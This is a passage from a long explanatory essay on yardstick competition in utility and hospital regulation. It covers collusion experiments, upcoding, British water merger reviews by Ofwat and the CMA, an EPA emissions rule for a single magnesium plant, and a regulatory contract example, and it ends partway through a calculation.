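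A larger experiment gave a result more favourable to Shleifer's rule. Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015), in *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, put more than 400 students into groups of two or three, with firms of equal or different sizes, and let them chat anonymously before each round. Under both rules, the groups colluded fully in 53 per cent of rounds, charging a price of 12. When they didn't collude, Shleifer's rule kept prices lower, and the average price over all rounds was 9.71 under Shleifer's rule and 10.32 under the other. With two equal firms, the case closest to the earlier experiment, Shleifer's rule again gave the higher price, though the difference could have been chance. Both averages were far above the price of 1 that theory predicts for Shleifer's rule without collusion.

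Dijkstra and colleagues also tried capping both firms' prices at the lower of their two costs. This rule did worst, with full collusion in 92 per cent of rounds. A firm that cuts its costs below its partner's lowers its own price by the same amount, so neither firm gains by breaking the agreement.

Similar firms seem to collude more easily. When the cap was the industry's average cost, three equal firms colluded fully in 72 per cent of rounds, while three firms with sizes in the ratio 6:4:2 did so in 34 per cent. *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (2017) finds that adding more firms of equal size can also make collusion easier under this kind of cap, in theory and even more so in the laboratory. Each firm's own cost then counts for less in the average, so firms do less well acting alone and gain more from an agreement. Regulators therefore face a trade-off,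 because having many similar firms also gives them the least noise.

These experiments probably exaggerate the danger. The students risked no fines, and no group had more than three members, whereas Medicare compared over 5,000 hospitals, which could hardly have reached an agreement. The Dutch study cites research from 1995 suggesting that collusion among British water companies was unlikely.

Regulators can also design their rules to deter collusion. *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) models two firms that share the same true cost, either high or low, and report it to the regulator repeatedly. If the reports differ, the regulator concludes that the firm reporting a high cost is lying. Fining the liar doesn't rule out collusion, because the reports match when both firms lie. Rewarding the honest firm works better, since a large enough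 reward makes honesty the better choice in any single round, whatever the other firm reports. But if the reward is too large, firms with high costs will claim low ones. Because large rewards may be unrealistic, the paper also considers auctioning the monopolies when they expire, which tempts each firm to underbid the other and win both. This makes collusion harder if the monopoly rights last long enough and the firms are moderately patient, but easier if the firms are very impatient.

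In *Collusion-proof yardstick competition*, Tangerås (2002) considers firms that must agree to collude before they learn their costs and can't communicate afterwards. Collusion then harms society only if the firms can commit to paying each other, so a regulator who can detect and stop these payments removes most of the problem. In an earlier version of the paper, Tangerås found that the best collusion-proof scheme gives low-cost firms stronger incentives, and high-cost firms weaker ones, than the regulator would otherwise choose.

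Firms can have reason to exaggerate their costs even without an agreement. Japanese regulators of regional transport include each firm's own costs in the average that sets its allowance. *Yardstick Competition and Franchise Bidding* (Harada and Yamauchi, 2014) shows that, in a model with two firms under this rule, each does best by claiming high costs, whatever the other claims, because every £1 of exaggeration adds 50p to its own allowance. If the regulator leaves out a firm's own figure, the firm neither gains nor loses by lying, so two firms that trust each other can still exaggerate for each other's benefit.

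### Quality that the accounts don't show

The Dutch study calls it quality shaving when a firm gains an advantage over its peers by lowering quality, as a hospital does when it sends patients home too soon. A water company can do it by letting the pressure fall, and its customers can't switch to another supplier.

A regulator can also compare firms on quality if it can measure it. Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, scored companies on more than 20 aspects of service, from water pressure to how often they read meters. For 2000–01 it raised the price limits of five companies with good service by 0.5 per cent, and lowered those of five with poor service by the same amount. Since 2012, Medicare has penalised hospitals whose readmission rates are too high compared with the national average.

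If quality is too expensive to measure, the remedy is to weaken the incentive to cut costs, and the more quality matters, the weaker the incentive should be. Laffont and Tirole reached this conclusion in 1991, and the Dutch study applies it to dangerous industries and nuclear power. This means giving up full yardstick competition in the sectors where a mistake does the most damage.

Yardstick competition doesn't have to lower quality. In the model of hospitals and schools in *Yardstick Competition and Quality* (Tangerås, 2009), a regulator who controls cost and quality together spends part of the money saved by comparing firms on better quality. With two firms, spending on quality can rise or fall when a regulator introduces yardstick competition.

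### Patients in the wrong group

Hospitals can improve their results by changing how they describe their patients or which patients they treat. Both are easier when the regulator has to sort cases into groups before comparing them. *Hospital Reimbursement in the Presence of Cherry Picking and Upcoding* (Savva, Debo and Shumsky, 2023) reviews the evidence for "upcoding", placing a patient in a group that earns a higher fee. German hospitals earn more for very premature babies, whom the rules identify by birth weight, with thresholds such as 1,000 and 1,500 grams. After the fees were introduced, hospitals reported many more babies just below the thresholds and fewer just above them. Researchers estimated the extra payments between 2003 and 2010 at €100 million. An American estimate for heart failure alone was as high as $993 million a year.

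Cherry picking means avoiding patients who will cost more than the fee. Medicare tried to discourage it by dividing patients into finer groups, so that each fee is closer to the cost of treatment. The number of groups grew from 467 in 1983 to 761 in 2020. Concussion had two groups at first, and Medicare paid 33 per cent more for patients with complications. By 2020 it had three, and Medicare paid 64 per cent more for the most serious group than for the mildest.

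Savva and colleagues extend Shleifer's model to show why grouping similar patients isn't enough. Even if every patient in a group cost the same to treat, the hospitals would split into two kinds. Some would treat everybody and invest heavily in efficiency. Others would turn away complex patients and invest little, and they would save more on investment than they lost on treatment. Upcoding makes matters worse by putting cheap patients into expensive groups, which lowers the average cost there and makes the truly ill patients in those groups unprofitable. Under some conditions, finer groups leave society worse off.

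One remedy for upcoding and cherry picking is to add a bonus or penalty when a hospital treats more or fewer patients in a group than other hospitals' figures would suggest. A hospital that moves a patient from a mild group to a serious one then has fewer patients than expected in the mild group, and the regulator can set the rates so that upcoding no longer pays. Cherry picking is harder to stop completely, but any penalty reduces it. This remedy also needs comparators, because the expected number of patients comes from other hospitals.

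### Investments that help everybody

Under Shleifer's rule, an inventor keeps none of the gain from an idea once its peers have copied it perfectly, but this does not apply to every investment. The Dutch study reports a 1998 result by Dalen that yardstick competition strengthens the incentive for investments that help only the firm making them, such as knowledge of how to organise its own crews, and weakens it for investments that the whole industry can use. Sobel's *A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition* (1999) reached a similar conclusion. According to Savva and colleagues' summary, yardstick competition gets firms to work at cutting costs but may not get them to innovate.

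The Dutch study is less pessimistic. It argues that Dalen and Sobel leave out the pressure that comparison puts on slack managers and the few years between price reviews, during which an inventor keeps its gains. It also cites evidence that firms with more competitors improve their productivity faster, but those firms compete for customers and can win business with a new idea even if rivals copy it later. A water company can't win customers this way, so a regulator who wants shared research may have to pay for it separately.

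### Why regulators hold back

Economists have recommended yardstick competition since the 1980s, but few regulators use it in its pure form. Le Lannier (2009), in *Contractual Design and Renegotiation*, finds that most either regulate each firm separately or use weaker hybrids. One explanation is that firms differ too much. Another is that regulators can't credibly promise to let a firm lose money, and in her account this promise matters more when firms differ. For example, an accident on one company's gas network can raise its costs in a way nobody foresaw when the regulator set the rule, and the company then asks for new terms.

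The Dutch energy regulator won only about half of the court cases that companies and consumer groups brought against it, and it lost the one over its first benchmark for comparing networks. That benchmark used data envelopment analysis, which looks for a cheaper combination of inputs than the one a firm uses and treats any gap in cost as inefficiency. Stochastic frontier analysis instead assumes a formula for costs and attributes part of the gap to luck. The Dutch study explains that the two methods can rank the same firms differently, so a regulator can cite the first to justify a tough cap while the companies cite the second to blame their extra costs on bad luck, such as the weather. The study advises regulators to use both methods and examine where the results differ.

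The cost of the analysis is a weaker reason not to compare firms, at least in a large industry. One estimate for the British water industry was £15.8 million a year, or 71p per customer.

In Le Lannier's account, regulators can still use comparison. A regulator strong enough to resist pressure can set a rigid rule and keep to it. A weaker one can cover the losses of unlucky firms, which is expensive and weakens incentives, or agree from the start to revise certain terms once costs become clearer.

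A regulator can also compare firms without paying them according to the results. In what the Dutch study calls regulation by embarrassment, the regulator publishes how each firm did and relies on managers' concern for their reputation. This approach needs to meet only one of the four requirements, comparability. With no money at stake, firms are less likely to challenge the figures in court, and the regulator can more easily include firms from other countries. But managers who don't care about their public reputation have little reason to change.

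## What losing one comparator costs: evidence from utilities

When one regulated monopoly buys another, officials must judge whether the regulator can manage with one fewer independent company to compare. This is one of the few occasions when they have to decide how much a comparator is worth. The law has required this judgement for mergers of water companies in England and Wales since privatisation in 1989, and in several cases officials have tried to state the loss in pounds.

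### From accounts to cost targets

Ofwat sets the revenue each water company may collect for five years at a time. In its opinion on the 2021 takeover of Bristol Water, Ofwat said that its 2019 review had allowed about £50 billion of spending and had used comparisons between companies to set more than £40 billion of that. It counted 16 independent water companies before the takeover, ten of which also handled sewage.

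To assess everyday running costs, Ofwat fits equations to what companies have spent in past years. The equations predict each company's spending from how many properties it serves, how densely they are packed, how much pumping the terrain requires and how hard the water is to treat. Adjusting for these conditions serves the same purpose as the £3 a unit for hill towns in Shleifer's extended model. Ofwat then ranks the companies by actual spending as a share of predicted spending, so a company that spent 95 per cent of its prediction ranks above one that spent 105 per cent.

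Finally, Ofwat picks a company near the top of the ranking and assumes every other company can match its efficiency. In 2019 it picked the fourth-ranked company for water and the third for wastewater, which cut the industry's allowances by about £1.2 billion. Picking the next company down in each ranking would have cut them by only £450 million, and customers would have had to pay about £750 million more.

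The method is milder than Shleifer's rule. Each company's own past costs help shape the equations, companies can claim extra money for unusual conditions, and they share overspending or underspending with their customers. Ofwat also compares companies' forecasts for new investment and the service they give customers. It set the 2019 targets for supply interruptions, sewer flooding and pollution at the upper quartile, the level that separates the best quarter of companies from the rest. After a thaw in early 2018 left more than 200,000 customers without water for over four hours, Ofwat compared how the companies had prepared and demanded action plans from four of them.

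### A merger test about information

Ordinary merger control protects customers' choice between rivals, which water customers don't have. Under the special regime for water, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews British mergers, instead considers whether a merger would "prejudice" Ofwat's ability to make comparisons. It must ask for Ofwat's opinion and give it significant weight. If the CMA expects prejudice, it can still clear the merger if benefits to customers that wouldn't otherwise have arisen outweigh the harm. It can also accept a remedy that the companies offer, or open an in-depth investigation.

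The CMA's *Water and sewerage mergers* (2015), its guidance on the regime, explains how losing a company can do harm. The company may have been a strong performer that set a demanding benchmark for the others, or may have had conditions or ideas that made it especially useful for comparison. Its loss also leaves fewer observations for Ofwat's equations. The guidance also describes a form of the ratchet effect, in which companies expect future price limits to depend more on their own costs if Ofwat trusts its comparisons less.

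Regulators noticed the loss of independent water companies early. The CMA's *Final decisions on three Enterprise Act 2002 merger remedies concerning regulated water* (2017) recalls that in 1990 the Monopolies and Mergers Commission found that four groups controlled 15 of the 29 smaller, long-established water companies. Only about eight seemed free of control or major influence by another water company. The government made General Utilities, one of the four groups, reduce its stake in the company that owned Mid Kent Water from 29 per cent to no more than 19.5 per cent.

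Some later bidders had to cut customers' prices to make up for the lost comparator, and others couldn't merge at all. According to CMS's *Vivendi Water UK PLC and First Aqua (JV Co) Limited*, a law firm's account of the 2002 case, the government allowed the French group Lyonnaise des Eaux to buy Northumbrian Water in 1995 on condition that customers' prices fell by 15 per cent over six years. A year later it blocked two rival bids for South West Water. With only ten sewerage companies, the regulator already had trouble making reliable comparisons, and the Commission thought the benefit to customers would be temporary but the harm to regulation permanent.

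### Vivendi and Southern Water: is there a minimum number?

In 2002 Vivendi Water UK, a subsidiary of a French group, wanted to buy Southern Water. Vivendi already controlled three water-only companies and held 31.4 per cent of the group that owned a fourth, South Staffordshire. Southern was a valuable comparator because the regulator had used it as the benchmark for water running costs in 1999, and a year later it was still the most efficient company by that measure.

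Vivendi argued that the Competition Commission, the CMA's predecessor, could object only if it showed that the regulator was already down to the minimum number of companies. The Commission refused to name a minimum. It held that the harm is a matter of degree and depends on which company disappears and in what circumstances. The CMA took the same position in its 2015 guidance.

A majority of four commissioners thought the harm modest, partly because the regulator could also use other methods of comparison. They would have allowed the merger if Vivendi sold its stake in South Staffordshire. The fifth, Goodall, disagreed. His *Statement of dissent* (2002) cited advice from NERA, an economic consultancy, that the explanatory power of the regulator's models fell rapidly once there were fewer than about 20 companies. There were 22 at the time, but Goodall expected 21 before long because Folkestone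 and Dover, one of Vivendi's companies, lay next to Southern. He described how the two might merge without anybody deciding it. An executive might retire, the company might not find a local replacement, and the person doing the same job at Southern might help out "temporarily".

Goodall also thought the majority's remedy was nearly worthless. South Staffordshire already behaved independently, so making Vivendi sell its shares in the company would give the regulator no new information. He wanted Vivendi to also sell Three Valleys, its largest water company.

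The competition minister, Melanie Johnson, accepted that the merger would harm comparison but rejected the majority's remedy. Vivendi then proposed a smaller deal, in which it would take 19.9 per cent of Southern and the Royal Bank of Scotland would hold the rest. In 2003 the minister accepted undertakings that limited Vivendi to 25 per cent of the votes in Southern's holding company and barred it from acquiring Southern's assets.

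Later experience suggests that benchmarking gets worse gradually as companies are lost, rather than sharply below 20, though nobody has tested how far down this holds. For its 2014 review, Ofwat built its models by pooling five years of data from each of 18 water companies. Pooling helps less than the number of data points suggests, because a badly run company is usually still badly run the following year. Even so, Ofwat judged that its models could still work with one or two fewer companies. It found wastewater, with ten companies, harder to model.

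### Pricing a missing company

The method for estimating the price effect of a merger grew out of two purchases: that of Bournemouth Water in 2015 by Pennon, which owns South West Water, and that of Dee Valley Water the following year by Severn Trent. Ofwat (2016) set out the steps in its opinion on the Dee Valley merger. The analyst calculates the benchmark with the two companies separate, then again with their results combined, and takes the difference. They then work out how that difference would change every company's payments and add up the changes over the years, discounting later years.

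The upper quartile moves when the number of companies changes, even if no company's performance does. Under the usual statistical formula, with N companies it falls at position

1 + (N − 1)/4

in the ranking. With 18 companies that is 5.25, a mixture of the fifth and the sixth. With 17 it is exactly the fifth company, and with 16 it is 4.75, a mixture of the fourth and the fifth.

Suppose the equations predict that 17 companies will spend £10 billion in total. The best company spends 90 per cent of its predicted amount, the next 92 per cent, and so on in steps of two percentage points. The fifth company, at 98 per cent, sets the benchmark.

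| Merger | Companies left | Benchmark | Total allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 98% | £9.80 billion |
| The 9th and 14th companies merge | 16 | 97.5% | £9.75 billion |
| The 3rd company joins a much larger 14th | 16 | 99.5% | £9.95 billion |

Losing a strong performer costs customers £150 million in this example. A merger of two weak companies appears to save customers £50 million, but only because the benchmark has moved up the ranking. No company has become more efficient, and the regulator could have chosen a tougher benchmark without any merger. The CMA found many apparent savings of this kind in the Bournemouth case. It concentrated on the calculations that showed harm and didn't subtract the savings.

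A company that is average today may lead the industry at the next review. To allow for this, analysts use past rankings to estimate the chance that a company will move from one position to another, and weight the possible harms by those chances. The results depend heavily on the starting rankings. Dee Valley and Severn Trent ranked seventh and eighth for wholesale spending based on past costs, close enough to the top quarter for the calculation to show £3.3 million of harm over 30 years. They ranked fifteenth and thirteenth based on their business plans, and the calculation then showed no harm.

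| Estimated harm | Pennon and Bournemouth (2015) | Severn Trent and Dee Valley (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale cost benchmarks | £0–9 million | up to £3.3 million |
| Household retail costs | not among the main effects | up to £3.5 million |
| Service targets | £15–23 million | up to £3.6 million |
| Customer satisfaction scheme | £1–4 million | none |
| Loss of precision in the cost models | £6.3 million a year | £5.3 million a year |

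The 2016 figure for service targets comes from Ofwat's opinion and concerns supply interruptions. The CMA's *Anticipated acquisition by Severn Trent Plc of Dee Valley Group plc* (2016) gives £0.3–0.4 million for the same effect. Both figures are tiny in an industry that spends billions of pounds a year.

The loss of precision is hard to value. Severn Trent's consultants recalculated the models' margin of error as if the sample had one fewer company, and found that it would widen by 0.15 percentage points. They converted this into pounds by applying it to a year's wholesale water costs. But a less precise model is as likely to give a company too little as too much, so the CMA warned against reading the result as a cost to customers. Ofwat thought there might still be a cost, because a company that receives too little will challenge the model and claim for special circumstances, while one that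 receives too much will keep quiet. The corrections therefore tend to push bills up.

The merger of Dee Valley and Severn Trent was an easy case. Dee Valley had about 122,000 customers to Severn Trent's 3.3 million, and it ranked in the top quarter on only two measures, supply interruptions and the extra cost of serving households with meters. Ofwat and the CMA both concluded that losing it as a comparator wouldn't significantly harm comparison, and the CMA cleared the merger in December 2016. Ofwat warned, however, that these losses accumulate and that some future merger might leave it unable to rely on the models.

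### Pennon and Bristol Water: accurate or merely lower?

In June 2021 Pennon bought Bristol Water, which supplied 1.2 million people. This time Ofwat objected. Pennon and its consultants, Oxera, calculated that the merger would lower the industry's total allowance, and presented this as a benefit to customers. Ofwat replied that a lower allowance does not benefit customers if it is based on a less accurate estimate of what each company needs. A company given too little money may put off repairs, and one given too much keeps the surplus.

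Ofwat also criticised how Pennon had arrived at its figure. Pennon's forward-looking calculation treated companies' future performance as random, and any company that did worse than expected would lower the benchmark. Removing any company therefore tended to look like an improvement. The approach conflicted with Pennon's own promise to keep its management among the best in the industry. Pennon had also done a simpler calculation, which showed harm, but set it aside.

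Ofwat's own objection concerned density. Bristol Water's area is much more densely populated than South West Water's, and contrasts like this allow the equations to separate the effect of density from those of size and terrain. Combining the two companies' figures would shift the allowances of other companies with unusually dense or sparse areas, even though nothing about those companies had changed. The variance formula for a comparison leaves this out because it assumes that the regulator has already corrected for local conditions. An unusual company may help the regulator make that correction even if it is a poor direct comparator for every other company.

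Pennon also promised savings from running the companies together, citing its experience with Bournemouth. Ofwat accepted that mergers can save money, but doubted that this one would save as much as Pennon claimed. Bournemouth was a tenth of South West Water's size and ranked as the most efficient company in 2014, whereas Bristol was a third of South West Water's size and relatively inefficient. Pennon might also have made some of the Bournemouth savings without that merger, because Ofwat was pressing every company to cut costs at the time.

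In *Completed acquisition by Pennon Group plc of Bristol Water Holdings UK Limited*, its December 2021 decision, the CMA largely sided with Ofwat. It found a realistic prospect that the merger would make it harder to set cost allowances, though not service targets, and too little evidence that the benefits would outweigh this harm. Pennon had argued that Ofwat could regulate well with far fewer companies, but the CMA thought this implausible unless Ofwat substantially rethought its methods.

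### What separate accounts preserve

Pennon avoided an in-depth investigation by offering to keep reporting on the two businesses separately. It undertook to report each one's past and forecast costs, and the conditions that drive them, in enough detail for Ofwat to set two price controls. The CMA accepted these undertakings on 7 March 2022. When Pennon bought Sutton and East Surrey Water in 2024, the CMA again found that the merger was likely to harm Ofwat's ability to compare companies. Pennon again offered separate reporting, and in May the CMA said it might accept.

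Separate reporting preserves the number of rows in the data and the contrast in density, but not independent management. Ofwat noted about Dee Valley that companies with the same owner tend to adopt similar practices. If Pennon's engineers choose the wrong method of finding leaks for both South West and Bristol, two accurate sets of accounts will reflect the same mistake, and the regulator may mistake the result for an inherent feature of water supply.

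A common owner also has weaker incentives. Suppose Shleifer's rule applied to 16 companies of equal size and one owner held two of them. Saving £1 at one company lowers the other's revenue by a fifteenth of a pound, so the owner keeps 93p. An owner of k companies out of N keeps

1 − (k − 1)/(N − 1)

of each pound saved. With eight of the 16, that is 53p. An owner of all 16 keeps nothing, even if the regulator still receives 16 separate and honest sets of accounts. Ofwat's rule differs from Shleifer's in its details, but an owner whose companies help to set one another's targets has the same reason to hold back.

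The remedy also depends on how a merged company divides its shared costs. If one head office serves Bristol and Devon, someone has to decide how much of its rent to assign to each. Goodall's retiring executive shows how quickly shared costs can multiply.

### Electricity networks and American telephones

Parliament extended the idea to energy networks in 2023. The CMA first applied the new test when the Spanish group Iberdrola, which already owned two British electricity distribution areas through ScottishPower, bought the owner of Electricity North West. Oxera's *Water mergers* cites the CMA's March 2025 decision for the point that a merger in a regulated monopoly industry can also make companies easier to compare, for instance by making them more alike. Oxera advised Iberdrola in the case, but the argument is sound within its limits. The Dutch study's point about comparability implies that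 a regulator may learn more from a few similar firms than from many dissimilar ones.

In the American telephone case, regulators used comparisons to judge companies' conduct more than their costs. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the large local telephone companies to let rivals connect to their networks. A company could claim that a particular kind of connection was technically impossible, and regulators could most easily test the claim by finding another company that already provided it. When SBC, whose territory included Texas and California, sought to buy Ameritech, which served the Great Lakes states, the Federal Communications Commission listed the loss of an independent benchmark among the merger's main harms, along with the loss of two companies that might have entered each other's territory and a stronger incentive to discriminate against rivals. It approved the merger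 in October 1999 with about 30 conditions, including performance measures with payments for falling short. Much of the benefit of comparison requires only one other company, since one working example disproves a claim of impossibility.

### The case for letting companies merge

The estimates give critics of the special regimes a reasonable case. When South East Water and Mid Kent Water merged, the Competition Commission estimated in its 2007 report that the merger would save at least £3.1 million a year in running costs alone. One year of those savings is about equal to the largest estimate of the wholesale cost, over 30 years, of losing Dee Valley as a comparator. The Commission required a price cut and let the merger stand, because splitting the companies would have lost the savings. Ofwat has since given merging companies a little more room to make this argument. Its 2025 method cuts the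 number of criteria from seven to four and, partly at Oxera's suggestion, allows for modelling a merger with its verified benefits included.

The small estimates, though, leave out most of the effect on incentives because they hold managers' behaviour largely fixed. They also come from companies that at least 15 others resembled to some degree. They can't simply be added up, because each loss is measured against the remaining companies, and the CMA expects each successive merger to do more damage than the one before. Ofwat's £750 million is the amount of money that depends on the whole ranking, not the value of one small company in it.

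A more basic objection is that the models were never good enough to deserve this protection. Anglian, Northumbrian, South East, Southern and Wessex all disputed their settlements after Ofwat's 2024 review, and the CMA had to decide them afresh. It published its final decisions in March 2026 (Oxera, *CMA PR24 water redeterminations*, 2026). In response to concerns about Ofwat's equations, the CMA built a simpler set, described in its *Base Costs Modelling Working Paper* and designed to include the economic and engineering factors that best predict routine costs. Two competent bodies had preferred different equations for the same companies, much as the Dutch energy regulator's two methods could rank the same networks differently.

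In July 2025 the Independent Water Commission, set up by the British and Welsh governments and led by Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, criticised Ofwat for relying too heavily on econometric models and too little on knowledge of each company. It recommended supervisors who would follow individual companies closely, as bank supervisors do. The government immediately announced that it would abolish Ofwat and give its work to a single new water regulator, which requires an act of Parliament. A white paper in January 2026 adopted the idea of a supervisory team for each company. The Water (Special Measures) Act of February 2025 had given Ofwat power over executives' bonuses but did not change its use of comparisons.

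Supervision of this kind can reveal problems that a ranking misses, such as pipes that every company has neglected equally. But a supervisor who has to decide whether Wessex Water's plan for replacing its mains costs too much will still want to know what other companies pay per kilometre.

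## What oversight loses when only one firm is left

If the water mergers had gone on until one company supplied all of England and Wales, the regulator would still have auditors, engineers and the company's accounts for every past year. But it would have lost what it used to learn from the other companies, and it could replace only part of that.

The allowance for common shocks is the easiest part to replace. A regulator can tie the price cap to a published electricity price, and a good index may remove common shocks better than a neighbour's costs do. In the earlier example with £6 common shocks, subtracting one neighbour's cost cut the noise variance from 52 to 32. An index that accounted for three-quarters of the variance from common shocks would cut it to 25. But an index covers only what somebody outside the company measures. If river water becomes harder to treat everywhere, the sole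 company will report higher costs, and the regulator can't tell whether the water or the management caused the increase.

Peers also show that a standard is achievable. If a company calls a leakage target impossible and its neighbour meets it, the company has to explain why it can't. Without a neighbour, the regulator can ask engineers for a calculation, pay for a trial, or point to the company's own best year. But the company knows its pipes better than the engineers do and can dispute their assumptions, and its best year shows only what it has already managed.

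Unusually high costs are harder to spot when there are no other companies to compare against. A company that spends 20 per cent more than predicted stands out when fifteen others are within 5 per cent. A sole company's record can reveal a sudden change, such as a jump in burst pipes, but not waste that has stayed the same for ten years. The regulator also loses the pressure that a published ranking puts on companies. It can still announce that the company missed its targets, but the managers can reply that the targets were unrealistic, and there are no other companies' results to test that claim.

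Regulators can also point to other firms in court, where a judge is more likely to accept a demand that those firms already meet. With only one firm, the judge has to choose between the regulator's estimate of what is achievable and the firm's. The regulator can avoid this dispute by adopting the firm's existing performance as the standard, since the firm can hardly call it impossible. American air pollution law has led to almost exactly this result.

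### One magnesium plant

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit toxic emissions industry by industry, and sets a minimum strictness called the floor. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Primary Magnesium Refining* (2003), a proposal for one industry, explains how the floor works. Limits for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average of the best-performing 12 per cent, or of the best five if the industry has fewer than 30 plants. Limits for new plants must at least match the best-controlled similar plant. EPA can set stricter limits after considering the cost.

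The floor is a relative standard, set by what other firms achieve, rather than an absolute one, which is fixed without reference to them. In an industry of 200 plants, the best 24 set the floor and most of the others have to improve. In an industry of five, the best five include every plant. Magnesium refining had one plant, US Magnesium's at Rowley, Utah, which made the metal from Great Salt Lake brine and generated about three pounds of chlorine for every pound of magnesium. EPA concluded that the plant's own pollution controls set the floor, both for the plant itself and for any refinery built later.

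Utah had already written limits for most pollutants into the plant's operating permit. EPA compared some of them with test results, in pounds per hour:

| Emission point and pollutant | Test results | Utah's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spray dryers, dust | 25 to 53, average 37 | 100 |
| Spray dryers, hydrochloric acid | 51 to 82, average 68 | 200 |
| Melting system, fine dust | 2.1 to 5.7, average 3.9 | 13.1 |
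| Gas collected around the melting system, chlorine | 16.6 to 25.9, average 19.9 | 26.0 |
| Storage bins, hydrochloric acid | none yet | 47.5 |

EPA called the state's limits reasonable stand-ins for the plant's actual performance and proposed them all as federal limits. It had a fair argument for leaving a margin, because a plant must meet its limit at all times and a few tests may miss the worst days. But the margins run from almost nothing for chlorine to more than double the highest result for the dryers' acid. With several refineries to compare, EPA could have seen how much a well-run plant's results vary from their average.

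Utah had no limit for dioxins, a group of highly toxic compounds, so EPA had to set one. It chose 36 nanograms per cubic metre, the highest result from the plant's six test runs. The only party to send substantive comments on the proposal represented the plant, and it asked for a limit of 65, about three times the average of the tests. EPA refused in the final rule. It had simulated 5,000 runs from the six results and found that the average of three runs, which decides whether the plant complies, would stay below 32 in 99 cases out of 100. With tests every two and a half years, the plant would exceed the limit no more than once in 250 years if it kept operating as before.

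The simulation shows how much this plant's emissions vary, but not whether they are high for a magnesium refinery. The rule also required no improvement, since the plant already had all the equipment it needed and the only cost was about $43,000 for monitoring and records. EPA wanted the dioxin limit to keep later process changes from raising emissions, which a standard based on a single firm can still do.

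To require larger reductions, EPA would have had to go beyond the floor. It considered a filter that destroys dioxins, estimated that it would remove 2.4 grams a year at a cost of $390,000 a year, and decided against it. The method also gives a sole plant an incentive to pollute more during tests, because a dirtier test run leads to a looser limit. For most of its tests, EPA could say only that, as far as it knew, they took place under normal conditions.

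The same difficulty came up again when EPA (2021) proposed a limit for a stack that releases chlorine, mainly when the plant's chlorine-recovery unit is out of action. The company and the state assumed that the stack's scrubber, which washes chlorine out of the gas, removed 95 per cent of it. Nobody had test data to confirm this, and EPA proposed 95 per cent as the minimum. A different system might have removed 98 per cent, at an estimated $4,657 per ton of chlorine removed, and EPA had accepted similar costs per ton for other pollutants in other industries. It decided against the stricter limit mainly because it didn't know how well the existing scrubber worked or what the new system would cost in such an unusual industry. The company therefore benefited from the lack of test data. EPA extended the comment period to March 2021, and its history of the rule lists no final version since.

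The law also has a second stage, which doesn't depend on comparison with other plants. EPA must decide whether the remaining emissions are safe, and it normally accepts a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 100 in a million for the most exposed person. For Rowley it estimated 0.08 in a million. It also found that when the company rebuilt one of its pollution controls, every six or seven years, chlorine in a car park shared with a neighbouring factory could briefly reach 11 times the level considered harmless. So an absolute standard can identify a danger even when there is no other plant to compare. But the cancer risk is low partly because the nearest homes are some 26 kilometres away. A badly run refinery could pass the test there, because the test measures harm to people, not how much cleaner the plant could be.

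The industry now has no working plant. According to KSL's *Utah picks new mineral contractor for US Magnesium site*, US Magnesium stopped extracting minerals about five years ago after equipment failures and filed for bankruptcy in 2025. Utah bought the site for $30 million and in November 2026 chose a Texas company, Mariana Minerals, to plan a restart with different technology. Winslow's *Inside U.S. Magnesium, the industrial plant Utah bought* (2026) reports that the plant was still idle in December. Mariana says its method will eliminate the air emissions that caused trouble before. If it does, EPA will have a second operator's results to compare with US Magnesium's.

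### When the whole trade is behind

A standard based on comparing many firms can still be too lax, because all of them may be slow to adopt something useful. American courts faced this problem after two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Norfolk, Virginia, in March 1928 with coal barges for New York. A gale off New Jersey sank one barge from each tow. The tugs had no radio receivers. With receivers, the crews would have heard the storm warnings in time to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. In *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) gave the appeal court's judgment against the tugs' owner.

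Tug owners didn't generally supply radios. According to Casebriefs, a website for law students, the sets on other tugs were partly toys that the owners didn't supervise, but a reliable set cost little. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but held that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Go Syfert's page *The Tj Hooper* shows that courts were still quoting the passage in 2000.

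This ruling matters a great deal for a sole firm, whose own habits are the common practice of its industry. Without it, the firm could set its own legal standard by doing nothing. Hand did have comparators, though, because four other tugs on the same route had working radios and avoided the storm. They showed that radios worked, though not that radios were customary. One example is enough to show that something works, as it was for the American telephone regulators.

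Hand judged the barges themselves by an absolute standard. A barge is seaworthy if it can do the job it undertakes, and since March gales are common north of Cape Hatteras, a coal barge on that route has to survive one. The owner's own agent also gave him a limit, testifying that a barge taking in five inches of water was unseaworthy. A crewman swore that one of the lost barges had been taking in a foot or more a day before it left port. The overseer of a sole firm can likewise ask what the job requires and hold the firm to limits that its own engineers accept.

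Costs are harder to judge from events. A gale shows whether a barge can survive it, but no comparable event shows that a water company spent £10 million too much.

### Two contracts for one company

A menu of contracts is the best tool economic theory offers a regulator with only one firm. The earlier menu offered a tough cap or full reimbursement. With Laffont and Tirole's own model, the regulator can choose the terms using a little arithmetic.

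Suppose a water company's cost without any special effort, β, is equally likely to be £3 million or £3.5 million. Its actual cost is β − e, and making the effort e is as unpleasant for the managers as losing e²/2, with all amounts in millions of pounds. Each pound the regulator pays the company costs society an extra 25p, because taxes discourage useful work. Laffont suggested a similar figure, 30p, for rich countries and well over a pound for poorer ones, according to Armstrong and Sappington.

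A regulator who could see β would ask for an effort of 1 in either case, because at that point the burden of a little more effort on the managers equals the money it saves. The company's cost would be 2 or 2.5, and the regulator would reimburse it and pay a fee of 0.5 to compensate for the effort.

If the regulator can't see β, a low-cost company will claim to be a high-cost one. It can reach a cost of 2.5 with an effort of only 0.5, which the managers value at 0.125, so it keeps 0.375 of the fee. It will accept the tougher target of 2 only if that pays at least as well. In general, if the regulator asks a high-cost company for an effort of e, the low-cost company's information rent is

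e²/2 − (e − 0.5)²/2 = 0.5e − 0.125

The regulator can therefore reduce the rent by asking less of the high-cost company. Each small reduction in e lowers the rent by half as much, and society gains 25 per cent of that, or 0.125 per unit of effort. It also wastes money, because effort below 1 saves more than it costs. The waste is 1 − e per unit, and with the extra cost of taxes it comes to 1.25 × (1 − e). The two are equal at

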